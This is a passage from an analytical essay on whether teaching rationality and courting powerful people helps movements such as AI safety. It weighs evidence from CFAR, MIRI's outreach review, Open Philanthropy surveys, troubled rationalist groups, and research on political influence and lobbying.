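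Some psychologists doubt that there is a general skill to teach. John Sweller, an educational psychologist, has argued that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. EducationHQ's *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight* presents both his view and that of Michael Noetel, one of the 2025 team, who thinks students can and should learn to make sound decisions. Morewedge and colleagues cite earlier findings that support Sweller's view. Weather forecasters know how much to trust their own rain forecasts but are overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers with training in logic contradict themselves about moral dilemmas much as other academics do.

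If Sweller is right, a group that wants better thinking about AI should teach people about AI. The gains on untaught problems in Pittsburgh and Paris count against the strongest version of his view, but they carried over only from one way of testing for confirmation bias to another. The experiments did not show that a game about a missing neighbour improves people's opinions on unrelated subjects such as monetary policy.

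The results suggest that a good teacher can change more than 1% of students, the figure in the worked example, at least for a few weeks and on problems like the ones they practised. A blog has a harder task because its readers get no score or practice questions, and most will never sit through an 80-minute lesson. The 1% could be right for a blog, but none of these experiments tests it.

### Whether better reasoners join the causes

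Yudkowsky's case also depends on better reasoners applying their skills in the right places. There is much less evidence for this, and some of the reasons to doubt it come from his own essays.

Someone who has learned that a correlation doesn't prove a cause can apply the rule selectively. Bishop and colleagues give the example of capital punishment, where a student may decide on ideological grounds whether it deters crime, without noticing that the question has the same structure as one about an exercise programme. A student who does notice could still demand controlled evidence only from the other side, and the class would have made them better at doing so. Practising on politically charged cases might prevent this, but the surveys did not measure how students used the rules in political arguments.

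Learning about bias also doesn't reliably make people suspicious of themselves. In the study of risk analysts, both the analysts and the students rated themselves less biased than the average person, before and after training. Changes in that rating were unrelated to changes in how biased they actually were. So a person could reason somewhat better after a workshop and still be far too sure of their conclusions.

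Yudkowsky also worried that the people most attracted to rationality were bad at working together. People who reason well add little to any cause if they won't join it or stay with it. He described the type (atheists, libertarians, programmers, science fiction fans) as quick to voice disagreement, reluctant to agree aloud, and too demanding before they will join anything. He compared this to fifty people dividing a sum of money when each insists on a fifth of it. After a tidal wave in Thailand, he wrote, a relief project would do far better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Richard Dawkins to mobilise atheists.

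Better reasoners will help a cause only if its case is sound, and that applies to the movement's views on AI too. All of Yudkowsky's examples were causes he favoured, but someone campaigning to keep marijuana illegal could have made the same appeal for clear thinking. A group that teaches reasoning despite the risk of losing members shows some confidence in its own arguments, which is a point in its favour.

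He was right that people would find their way to other causes. Enough rationalists went on to effective altruism and AI safety that some members complained hardly anyone capable was left to run things for rationality itself. But few of those who left put anything back into the shared project, which was a gap in the plan. Their choices may also reflect a selection effect, as Tallinn's did, more than anything they were taught.

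### CFAR's narrower aim

CFAR might have provided the evidence that Yudkowsky wanted. Its founders at first imagined improving the reasoning of hundreds of thousands of people, or millions, through clubs and schools. By 2012, when they ran their first short workshops, they had mostly given up that idea and focused on people who were easy to teach because they would pay, practise and care about the result. Anna Salamon, one of the founders, liked this partly because CFAR would be accountable to its students.

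In practice CFAR answered to others too. Donors worried about AI paid for much of its work. It tried to attract people who seemed unusually likely to help the world, and to influence what they did afterwards. By the definitions in the previous section, some of that was recruitment, so CFAR did not simply trust its students to find the right causes on their own. Salamon now thinks the recruitment conflicted with improving people's reasoning in ways she did not see at the time.

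Outsiders continued to believe that CFAR aimed to improve everyone's reasoning, and passages on its website about the economic and political future of society encouraged this belief. Salamon has since called the organisation's public statements deceptive, in a way she thinks is common. Staff had conflicting hopes for CFAR and avoided disappointing supporters who shared any of them. A former colleague says this doesn't describe their own work and that they tried hard to be honest. Staff who were there between 2017 and 2021 tried to agree on a goal, but largely failed.

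CFAR's early website also promised long-term follow-ups of people it had admitted at random, which would have been a much better test than most of those in the 2025 review. Its everyday testing was less formal, according to Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Staff tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and kept the ones that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. That is a sensible way to improve a workshop, but it doesn't show whether people left with more accurate beliefs, since a pleasant few days among like-minded people would also make them happier.

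Salamon maintains that years of hard work on the teaching did give many participants useful thinking skills. Other members of the movement also report gains, though often modest ones. One long-time reader credits Yudkowsky's essays with ending a habit of arguing about politics online, and credits friends from local meetups with better health and a good investment in bitcoin. An exam on biases would not measure such benefits, and a sceptic could attribute them to making friends.

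### Groups that did harm

The most serious objection from inside the movement is that its teaching helped some people reason their way into disaster. Ozy Brennan, a writer and member of the community, interviewed ten people connected with its troubled groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The worst is the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Another, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, some teams ended up fighting each other with occult rituals.

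Brennan traces part of this to Yudkowsky's essays, which seemed to promise an art of thinking that would solve readers' problems and admit them to the small elite shaping humanity's future. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, many of whom can't easily leave a group that treats them badly. The danger grows because the movement also counts it a virtue to take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever one's beliefs imply, and to be willing to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Someone who does both with a mistaken belief can go badly wrong before anyone stops them.

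Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to their belief that one should always escalate when threatened, which came from an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Brennan admits to speculating about the group's inner workings, since it has no former members to interview. The evidence from Leverage is more direct. Researchers there set a firm intention to tell the truth and then reported what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with their partner could report not loving them, and leave. This attempt at self-knowledge made people's judgement worse.

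Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves were at the core of what happened, with isolation making it worse, so it would be a mistake to blame all of it on bad luck or bad leaders. In terms of the formula, a few people who act on terrible conclusions can do more harm than many slightly improved readers can offset. That weakens the earlier assumption that foolish readers have little effect on the total.

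In the community's defense, one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more prone to abuse and violence than anyone else, and that people notice their cases because the philosophy is so odd. Brennan doesn't compare rationalists with other subcultures, so this could be right. Brennan also thinks the community as a whole functions remarkably well, and mentions that its members worried early about both Covid and AI. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, took in people who were just as idealistic, and at least one who was depressed and unemployed. He learned to program there and got better.

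Brennan found that groups fairly consistently did better when people worked on something with an outside measure of success, such as writing programs or publishing papers, and worse when they spent ten hours at a time discussing one another's minds. Leverage's teams also kept their research secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not correct the rest. This is close to the data poverty that Yudkowsky had warned about. In one of his 2009 essays, he proposed that students of rationality should at some point leave the dojo and test their skills in the real world, instead of aiming to have students of their own. His readers received the essay badly.

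## Finding able people through writing

Even if essays about reasoning teach nobody to reason, they can help a movement by attracting people who already reason well. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was already debugging arguments when he found Yudkowsky's posts. If many recruits are like him, the essays would be worth publishing for the people they attract, even though training produces only modest gains.

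Suppose 10,000 people start a very long book about reasoning, and 100 of them already reason unusually well. If 20% of those 100 finish it, but only 1% of the others do, the finishers will be 20 able readers and 99 others. About 17% of the finishers will then reason unusually well, compared with 1% of the people who started, even if nobody learned anything. (These numbers are invented.) If the writer tested everyone's reasoning, the finishers would do better than the people who gave up, and it would be easy to credit the book for the difference.

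Some of these able readers would have helped the movement anyway. A student who reads the book and goes into AI safety might soon have heard of the field from a friend. In that case the book added perhaps a year of the student's work to the field, which is worth much less than a career.

### MIRI's outreach in 2013

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser compared two ways of attracting people. Direct outreach told people about MIRI's mission of working out how to control an AI smarter than humans. Indirect outreach introduced them to other ideas, such as applied rationality and effective altruism, that might help them understand the mission later.

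MIRI had decided to do less direct outreach that year, but its staff still gave talks at Stanford, Oxford, three technology companies and a summit for effective altruists, reaching about 195 people by Muehlhauser's recollection. He knew of donations that followed the summit talks, and thought this was because that audience had less inferential distance to cover. He had no specific evidence that the other talks had achieved anything beyond keeping existing supporters in touch. MIRI also held two events in the Bay Area, which drew about 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of the institute. It invited several major journalists to each, but no major press story resulted.

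The networking events did worst. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, those where staff talked about AI risk produced "negligible value". The staff had tried presenting the material in several ways, and he concluded that the inferential distance was too great for people who had never come across effective altruism, applied rationality or the study of global catastrophes.

MIRI's main piece of indirect outreach was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan-fiction novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry is adopted by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment. MIRI kept paying Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote new chapters. It also gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters.

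When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had become involved. He traced the story back to their first contact with MIRI's staff, its close friends, or something either group had produced. The most common first contact was the novel, followed by Yudkowsky's Sequences.

Muehlhauser thought the two kinds of outreach attracted different people. In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky had talked about AI directly to anyone who would listen, and mostly reached people interested in future technology. When he made basic arguments, their replies were like free association. The Sequences and the novel attracted people who wanted to reason better, and in MIRI's experience these readers were more likely to do something useful after hearing the case for its work. MIRI therefore planned to cut direct outreach further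 in 2014 and distribute more copies of the novel.

### How much MIRI's evidence supports

Muehlhauser started from people who had already helped, so he could not tell how many had read the novel and done nothing. The novel could therefore be the most common first contact without being the most persuasive. Suppose 300,000 people read it and 30 went on to help MIRI, while staff met 200 people at networking events and one of them helped. The novel would have brought in more helpers, but the events would have been fifty times as effective per person reached. MIRI might still reasonably prefer the novel, since another reader takes almost no staff time, while staff have to talk to each guest at an event.

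His question also limited the answers, because he was looking for people's first contact with MIRI, its friends or their work. Someone who had worried about AI for years because of a film or a university course would still count under whichever of MIRI's projects they met first. He published no counts and had no comparison group to show what similar people did without reading the novel.

The writing also had more time to produce results. By 2013 Yudkowsky's essays had been online for years and his novel for three, whereas the networking events took place in the year under review. Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong, estimated in a 2024 fundraising appeal that new readers who become active contributors usually take three or four years to do so, with a lot of in-person conversation along the way. Some guests at a 2013 event might therefore not have helped until 2016 or later.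 Still, the donations after the summit came within the year, so the right audience can respond quickly.

Website traffic provided evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory. The free paperback stopped in the middle of chapter 17, and that chapter got more visitors on the novel's website than any other except the first ten and the newest ones. Muehlhauser guessed that 100 to 400 people a month were going there to continue reading. Many people who got the free book evidently enjoyed it, but the traffic doesn't show whether they later helped MIRI.

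Muehlhauser said that MIRI was still gathering data that could overturn his conclusions, although he expected only slight adjustments. His judgement of the networking events is probably the most reliable part of the review, because MIRI had spent its own time on them and had no obvious reason to play down their success. But it concerns strangers who heard a pitch on AI, so it is weak evidence of what a friendship of several years might do.

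### Surveys of people who entered the field

Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a far more thorough survey of people doing, or interested in, work to protect the long-term future. Many of them worked on AI risk, preventing pandemics or building up the effective altruist community. It asked advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. It invited 242 of those people, and 217 answered a questionnaire that took about three hours.

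Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that several influences scored highly however Open Philanthropy measured them. They included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups; university and local groups themselves; and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The written works of Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer also scored highly, so some individual writers mattered about as much to the people studied as whole organisations did. CFAR and LessWrong did well on some measures and less well on others.

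Conversation mattered as well. When Rose looked at the few most important influences on each person, roughly 40% of the credit went to organisations, roughly 30% to people the respondent had dealt with directly, about 15% to written works, and about 10% to groups and discussion forums. Respondents also most often first heard of effective altruism or related ideas through personal contact. A friend, partner or relative was central in about 26% of cases, and someone the respondent knew played at least some part in 36%.

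These categories overlap more than one would guess from the percentages. If a friend mentioned the Harry Potter novel and the respondent loved it and went on to LessWrong, Rose normally credited the novel, not the friend. No one had introduced more than two of the 217 respondents, so the introductions came from many ordinary acquaintances. MIRI's networking events were a poor substitute for these introductions because a friend already knows what someone likes and can give them the right book.

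The survey also gives some evidence of a selection effect. Open Philanthropy asked people to name the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Only about half of the answers clearly concerned effective altruism, rationality or their communities. Other answers included a supportive family or an open-minded temperament. People with those advantages may have been on their way to doing something useful before they read Yudkowsky.

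However, people are unreliable judges of what influenced them. Rose checked 50 respondents' answers and found that about a fifth named one organisation or text as most important when answering freely, then ranked a different one above it when choosing from a list. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely, perhaps because it ran the survey and its staff could see who gave each answer.

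Rose also acknowledged that the data mostly record success stories, which was the main weakness of MIRI's review as well. Anyone the movement had put off completely would not have been invited. That could be a lot of people, because even these respondents reported disliking rationalist organisations and writings, or being badly affected by them, more often than they did for the others in the survey. The advisers who chose the respondents were also insiders, and some worked for organisations in the survey.

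Open Philanthropy ran another survey in 2023, with about 350 respondents. Lightcone, an interested party, published some of the results in its appeal. When respondents picked their four most important influences, they named 80,000 Hours about 125 times, university groups 90 times, Yudkowsky's writing 45 times, and the rest of LessWrong 40 times.

These totals don't account for cost. Lightcone divided them by each organisation's budget and got about 6.8 mentions per million dollars for its own work, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours and 5 for university groups. It called the calculation "an abuse of numbers", which is fair, since the gap is tiny and the budgets are partly guesses. LessWrong had a clearer lead in the 2020 data, where each point of reported influence cost about $46, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for CEA. This suggests that writing has been a cheap way to find people, but more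 money might not find many more, because LessWrong's users write most of its essays for free.

Effective altruists in general have become less likely to discover the movement through writing about rationality. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of it through personal contact, 13.5% through 80,000 Hours and 13.1% through a book, article or blog post. LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog were both declining as first sources, though possibly only because other routes grew faster. In 2020, Open Philanthropy found that LessWrong and the novel accounted for a somewhat larger share of its hand-picked respondents than of the wider movement, as one would expect if the writing selects for people whom a funder of AI safety would value. But the funder's advisers had often come from the same circles, so they may also have been choosing people like themselves.

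### A few excellent people or many enthusiasts

If writing works mainly by selection, it isn't obvious that a movement should try to grow. In June 2019 a LessWrong user posted *Should rationality be a movement?*, which recounts an argument with two members of the rationalist community, whose views the user merged into one. The user pointed out that effective altruism had far more organisations than the rationalists, conferences with waiting lists, groups at the most prestigious universities and support from Open Philanthropy. At some of its conferences, half the people seemed to want to become AI safety researchers. The rationalists had nothing like the Centre for Effective Altruism to build their movement, and the user thought that might be why they had achieved less.

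The other two replied that most of the progress on AI safety had come from a few people, and gave four examples:

- Leading intellectuals admired Scott Alexander's blog, the work of one man who had deliberately limited the growth of the community around it.
- Yudkowsky had influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book that persuaded many academics to take AI risk seriously, more than effective altruism had.
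- CFAR had been crucial in developing someone who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose conference at Asilomar in California set off a wave of AI safety research.
- About half of Open Philanthropy's recent hires were CFAR mentors or alumni, while 80,000 Hours had supplied it with no researchers, only people for other roles such as operations.

All four claims come from people defending their own community, and the user passed them on without evidence. The one about Bostrom is plausible, but his argument about the stakes of humanity's survival is older than Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky may have shaped the book's arguments without being the reason Bostrom cared about the subject. The claim about CFAR and the Future of Life Institute depends on how much one workshop organisation contributed to one person's development, which is very hard for outsiders to check.

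Even if the figure for Open Philanthropy's hires is right, it is weaker evidence of the workshops' influence than it appears. CFAR was already recruiting promising people, so a funder with similar tastes might have hired many of them without any workshop. Many people also belonged to both movements, so each could count the same person as its own success. One commenter noted that the central effective altruist organisations were full of people who read LessWrong or used to.

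The underlying disagreement was about how many enthusiasts become useful researchers. The two rationalists compared AI safety to building a nuclear bomb, where a small team of the best scientists would beat a much larger group of science enthusiasts. The user accepted that most people at the conferences were just enthusiasts, but expected some of them to succeed. Suppose a movement has 5,000 enthusiasts and a selective programme has 100 people, 20 of whom will do valuable research. The movement produces 50 such researchers if 1% of its members succeed, but only five if 0.1% do. The user thought that effective altruists' intelligence, good faith and useful contacts made the higher figure realistic, while the rationalists thought the research was too hard for that.

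They also doubted that most effective altruists were deeply committed to solving the problem rather than seeming to work on it, and feared that growth would corrupt the movement's judgement. One commenter disagreed, saying that effective altruists were the most committed people the commenter had ever met, but neither side offered more than impressions.

In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy's advisers gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so the advisers agreed with the rationalists that a few people matter far more than the rest. But the influences that helped many respondents generally also helped a large share of the most highly weighted ones, so the best people had mostly not come by a separate route. The weights were guesses, and the advisers had already selected everyone surveyed, so this is weak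 evidence for the user's side.

Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, has since made a point that supports both sides. He said that most concrete progress on the worst risks from AI, such as some of the export controls on advanced chips, had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. Many of them had read about AI risk long before. With so few people involved, an essay that found even five of them would have been well worth writing. But nobody could have named those five in advance, so a writer who wants to reach them has to publish for many others as well.

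### Audience size and simplification

As the worked example showed, total readership can be a poor measure of success. In its 2026 appeal, available on GreaterWrong, Lightcone reported that almost twice as many people visited LessWrong in 2025 as in previous years. But it said this would not matter unless the site reached influential people and improved their decisions. Lightcone expects most of LessWrong's effect to come from a very small number of crucial decision-makers.

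Lightcone also says that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, the writing has reached powerful people, but they run the companies building the technology that the movement fears. Attracting able readers doesn't ensure that they agree with the movement. In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone said that the community's harms were probably about as large as its benefits, and that it was unclear whether the overall effect was good or bad.

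Simplifying the ideas in a text will usually help it reach more people, including more able ones, but the text will do less to separate them from everyone else. If the author of the book that 10,000 people start published an easier version, half of the 100 able readers might finish it, along with 20% of the others. The easier version would then have 50 able finishers instead of 20, but also 1,980 others, so able people would make up about 2.5% of the total. If staff had to spend an hour with each finisher to identify the able ones, they would spend about 41 hours for each able person they found through the easier book, compared with about six for the harder one.

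The easier book is therefore better if able readers identify themselves, for example by sending in good work on a published problem. The harder book is better if the movement has to search for them, or if every reader will get a vote in how the community runs. Either book has to include the full chain of reasoning, because able readers such as Tallinn can only check an argument if its steps are written out.

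Yudkowsky's novel presented many of the same ideas as his essays through a story about a schoolboy wizard, and more people came to MIRI through the novel than through the essays. So a movement can look for a more enjoyable format before removing difficult ideas.

A demanding text also selects for things unrelated to reasoning, such as free time and a taste for fan fiction. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 30.2% of women and people who described their gender in other ways had first heard of effective altruism through personal contact, compared with 18.4% of men. Long essays may therefore miss able people whom a friend would have reached. The people who finish such texts may also have too much in common. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about how the field does research, describes young people who can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological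 island". A physicist who finds the rationalists' style irritating might be well placed to notice a mistake that everyone in the group has made.

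## The case for cultivating powerful people

A movement could approach powerful people directly instead of publishing essays and hoping that they read them. This would work only if a few people make most of the important decisions, the movement can get a hearing from them, the hearing changes what they decide, and the changes serve the movement's aims.

### A few fortunes and everyone else

Unequal control is easiest to see with money. In the mid-2010s one effective altruist calculated that recruiting Bill Gates, who then had about $79 billion, could bring in as much money as recruiting more than a million Americans with the median net worth of $44,900. The same person thought GiveWell's recruitment of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had probably done more good than everything else effective altruists had done to find donors.

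Another member gave figures to support the claim. Tuna and Moskovitz had pledged more than $3 billion, about half of their fortune. All the people in Giving What We Can, who promise part of their income to charity, had together pledged about $0.6 billion. In 2015 GiveWell raised a record $2.5 million from people who gave less than $5,000 each.

The claim looks right in dollars. Whether it is right about the good done depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. If the couple would have given it away anyway, GiveWell deserves credit only for the difference in good done between the charities it led them to and the ones they would have chosen. GiveWell also publishes its research, which may have helped persuade them.

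Other effective altruists replied that the richest 1% of Americans received only a little more than 10% of the country's income after tax, so everyone else could together give far more. But that 1% owned about 43% of the country's wealth, and rich people can give away a larger share of their income without hardship. A better objection is that billionaires are harder to recruit, because many other charities are courting them.

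Cultivating powerful people can also help spread rationality. One LessWrong commenter argued that if Gates, Jeff Bezos, Warren Buffett and Carlos Slim put their fortunes into spreading rationality, they could do more for it in a year than a small organisation could in ten.

### Whose preferences governments follow

Political control is harder to measure. In the best-known attempt, the political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey questions about 1,779 proposed American policies from 1981 to 2002. He estimated how many poor, middle-income and rich people supported each policy and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page concluded that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests.

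To represent the rich, Gilens used the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of just over $155,000. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Nobody in the 2013 thread proposed befriending people like these teachers for their power.

These families also mostly want what everyone else wants. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on 89.6% of them. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times over 22 years, a difference that could easily be chance. But the government adopted 37% of the new policies that only the rich favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

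Gilens answers this in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to earlier criticism from Enns. He distinguishes influencing policy from merely agreeing with it. A middle-income voter who happens to want what the rich want will often get it without having affected the outcome.

To separate the two, Gilens looked only at policies where one income group's support was more than ten percentage points higher than another's. Enns argues that this step produced the striking result. A commenter on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), an exchange with Enns on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gave an example of the danger. In the example, a government gives rich and poor equal weight, so a policy's chance of adoption is the average of their support.

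| Policy | Poor people in favour | Rich people in favour | Chance of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who studies only B and C, where the groups disagree, will find that adoption is equally likely whether the poor are for a policy or against it. The poor will seem to have no influence, though they have half of it. (By the same method, so will the rich.)

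Enns traces the apparent influence of the rich in Gilens's data to another pattern. Among policies with the same level of support from the rich, those the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass. Combining these policies with the ones the poor liked more makes the rich look more influential and the poor less so. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups can vanish or reverse in the combined data.

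Gelman asked whether that pattern didn't amount to the rich ruling. Enns replied that this would be an odd kind of advantage, because the pattern includes policies that rich people overwhelmingly opposed and poor people opposed even more. Both thought influence probably rises a great deal between the 90th percentile and the very top, but Enns stressed that Gilens's data cannot show how much.

Research elsewhere has not settled the matter. Persson and Sundell (2024), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, compared many countries and found that policies the rich support are somewhat more common than policies the poor support, with the middle class in between. The gap was not systematically related to inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or turnout. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. WEALTHPOL's *What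 Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* explains that the results depend on whether researchers model income groups together or separately, and that researchers still disagree about what the difference means.

A movement choosing whom to befriend can largely avoid this dispute over whose opinions policy follows, because it wants to know who makes the decisions. A senator who drafts a bill has more control over it than any voter, rich or poor. So the movement has a reason to court senators and billionaires, but the evidence gives it little reason to court people who are merely well off.

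Gilens also studied only policies that pollsters thought worth asking about. His findings are a poor fit for rules on the design of advanced AI, because most voters have no opinion on them for officials to follow. An adviser may have more influence on such rules than on taxes or abortion, though none of these researchers tested that.

### Getting a meeting

Access is hard to study because donors and lobbyists tend to approach politicians who already agree with them. A congressman who meets a donor might have done so without the donation. A real effect could also be hidden if donors give mostly to wavering politicians, because donations could then be correlated with disloyalty even if they worked.

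Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for half-hour meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

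About a dozen of the group's members in each district had agreed to attend, and all of them had given money to political campaigns. CREDO told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and the other 127 that they were "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same, and neither version claimed that anyone had donated to that representative.

| Who met the visitors | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
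| --- | --- | --- |
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Changing a few words made a meeting with the member or chief of staff about five times as likely. The numbers are small, eight offices against three, but a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Donors were hardly more likely than constituents to get some kind of meeting, but they met more senior people.

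Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the word "donor" worked. Staff may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how municipalities in five American states responded to freedom-of-information requests, and found no evidence of a similar advantage for donors. Both results could be right, since the law requires an office to answer such requests but doesn't require a congressman to take a meeting.

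The experiment makes the earlier worked example look optimistic. That example assumed the courting group had a 5% chance of turning each person it approached into a patron, or one patron for every 20 people. A group of ordinary constituents writing to 20 representatives could expect about half a meeting with a member or chief of staff. If they could call themselves donors, they could expect two and a half meetings. Two in five of those would have to grow into a lasting relationship to produce one patron.

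An introduction from a mutual friend presumably works better than a cold email. One effective altruist who had followed the debate about recruiting rich people wrote to some former colleagues, hoping to nudge a wealthy woman they all knew towards better charities. The writer got a reply within about ten hours and reported this as a success, but had been too excited to read it yet.

### What lobbyists' clients pay for

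CREDO's members didn't know the people in the offices they wrote to. Many lobbyists in Washington do have the kind of relationship that the commenter in the 2013 thread had in mind, because they once worked for the politician whose help their clients want. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examined what happened to such lobbyists when the senator they had worked for left office. They still knew as much about law and procedure, but they no longer had that friend in the Senate.

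Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when a senator they were connected to left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. An early version of the research, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also found a sharp drop when a small group of senators left unexpectedly. That makes it less likely that lobbyists had been winding down their business in anticipation. The London School of Economics, in *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*, gives the average loss as $177,000. The loss was larger for lobbyists whose contacts had sat on the committees that control taxes and spending.

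*Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that a lobbying firm's revenue also rises, by 10% to 20%, when a former official joins without registering as a lobbyist.

Clients are clearly paying for connections, but that doesn't show that the connections change decisions. A company might hire a senator's former aide to learn early what a committee is planning and prepare for it, or because it overestimates what the aide can do.

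The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after their senator left office. Most of what they sold must have been something other than access to that senator, such as other contacts or their knowledge of a subject. That should encourage a group with expertise, which would still have something to offer if its friend lost an election, unlike a group whose only asset was the friendship.

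### From a meeting to a decision

Kalla and Broockman also checked whether meetings led to support for the bill. Only nine representatives became cosponsors during the experiment, and the share who did was the same whether or not their offices were told about donors. Several of the nine had never answered the emails. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and Congress never voted on the bill. Kalla and Broockman therefore left open whether access leads to influence.

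The wider research on campaign money is no clearer. In a 2003 survey, more than three-quarters of the studies were inconclusive or contradicted the expected effect. Because donors choose whom to support, those studies could underestimate or overestimate what money achieves.

The argument for befriending the powerful is weakest on whether access changes decisions. Muehlhauser remarked that dozens of people working behind the scenes had secured some of the export controls on chips. If so, that is an example of access changing a decision. But he had worked for a funder of AI safety, so he was not a neutral source, and officials may have had their own reasons for wanting the controls. To know how much the advisers mattered, we would need to know what the officials planned to do before they heard the advice.

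Timing may matter more than seniority. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, which examines records of foreign lobbying, access has little value in itself but lets a group influence later actions, beginning with the drafting of a bill and committee amendments. A technical adviser can help staff define a "dangerous" system while they are still drafting the bill. By the public vote, the representative has probably announced a position that half an hour of argument is unlikely to change.

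### What the powerful person does with the idea

Even when advice changes a decision, it may not change it as the adviser hoped. A minister might accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but reject the idea that her own country should slow down. She might then fund the safety research her advisers wanted and, in the same budget, a national AI company.

Rich people's opinions are also hard to predict from their wealth. Branham and colleagues classified the policies on which the rich had won against the middle class. Those that passed included 15 conservative policies and 8 liberal ones. One of the liberal policies was access to the abortion pill RU-486, which most rich people supported and most middle-income people opposed. Anyone who befriends a rich person for their money also has to deal with their other opinions.

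Agreement may also be brief. A minister convinced at a meeting will hear somebody else's case the next day, and may be in a different job within a year. Or she may have wanted a scientist's support for something she had already decided to do. The relationship can then look successful for a long time, because she keeps quoting the group's papers and inviting its staff to dinner. If the group also depends on her for money, it has a reason not to check whether it is influencing her decisions.

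A group can reduce these risks by choosing people who already share its aims, but then it has less to change. Suppose an ally already makes 80 out of every 100 relevant decisions as the group would like, and friendship would raise this to 85. A sceptic makes only 20 such decisions, and friendship would raise this to 40. If the group has a 50% chance of befriending the ally and a 10% chance of befriending the sceptic, it can expect to improve 2.5 decisions by approaching the ally and 2 by approaching the sceptic. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would make the sceptic the better choice. Befriending someone who already agrees with the group about everything may achieve little.

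To test whether its advice makes a difference, a group can write down what a powerful person is likely to do without it before their first meeting. Two years later, it can compare that prediction with what the person did. Most organisations would find this uncomfortable, but without the comparison they will tend to credit themselves with whatever their friends did.

### When the contest is zero-sum

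Whateverfor's zero-sum objection depends on access being scarce, and it certainly is. Kalla and Broockman point out that an official who spends time on some people's concerns has less time for others'. Their figures fit this, since the word "donor" raised the rank of the official who came far more than it raised the number of meetings. The experiment doesn't show who would otherwise have had those officials' time.

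Suppose a newcomer wins the only half-hour a committee chair has free each week. If the newcomer's advice would improve a decision by five points and the average rival's advice would improve it by three, the newcomer will estimate their impact at five points, although the world gains only two.

The same applies to donations. A charity that persuades a billionaire to switch from another charity helps only if it spends the money better. If it persuades the billionaire to give away more in total, the other charities need not lose anything.

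The objection is weaker when the outsider has information the powerful person would not otherwise get. Legislators give access mostly to people who can offer electoral support or information that bears on policy, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*. Electoral support is close to zero-sum, because whatever helps one candidate hurts the opponent. If a visitor points out a loophole in a draft AI law, however, the chair can use that information in every later meeting and share it with colleagues. Because the chair benefits as well as the visitor, the exchange looks more like trade than influence peddling.

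Another expert might have pointed out the same loophole a month later, in which case the visitor saved a month. That could matter a great deal just before a vote but very little a year earlier.

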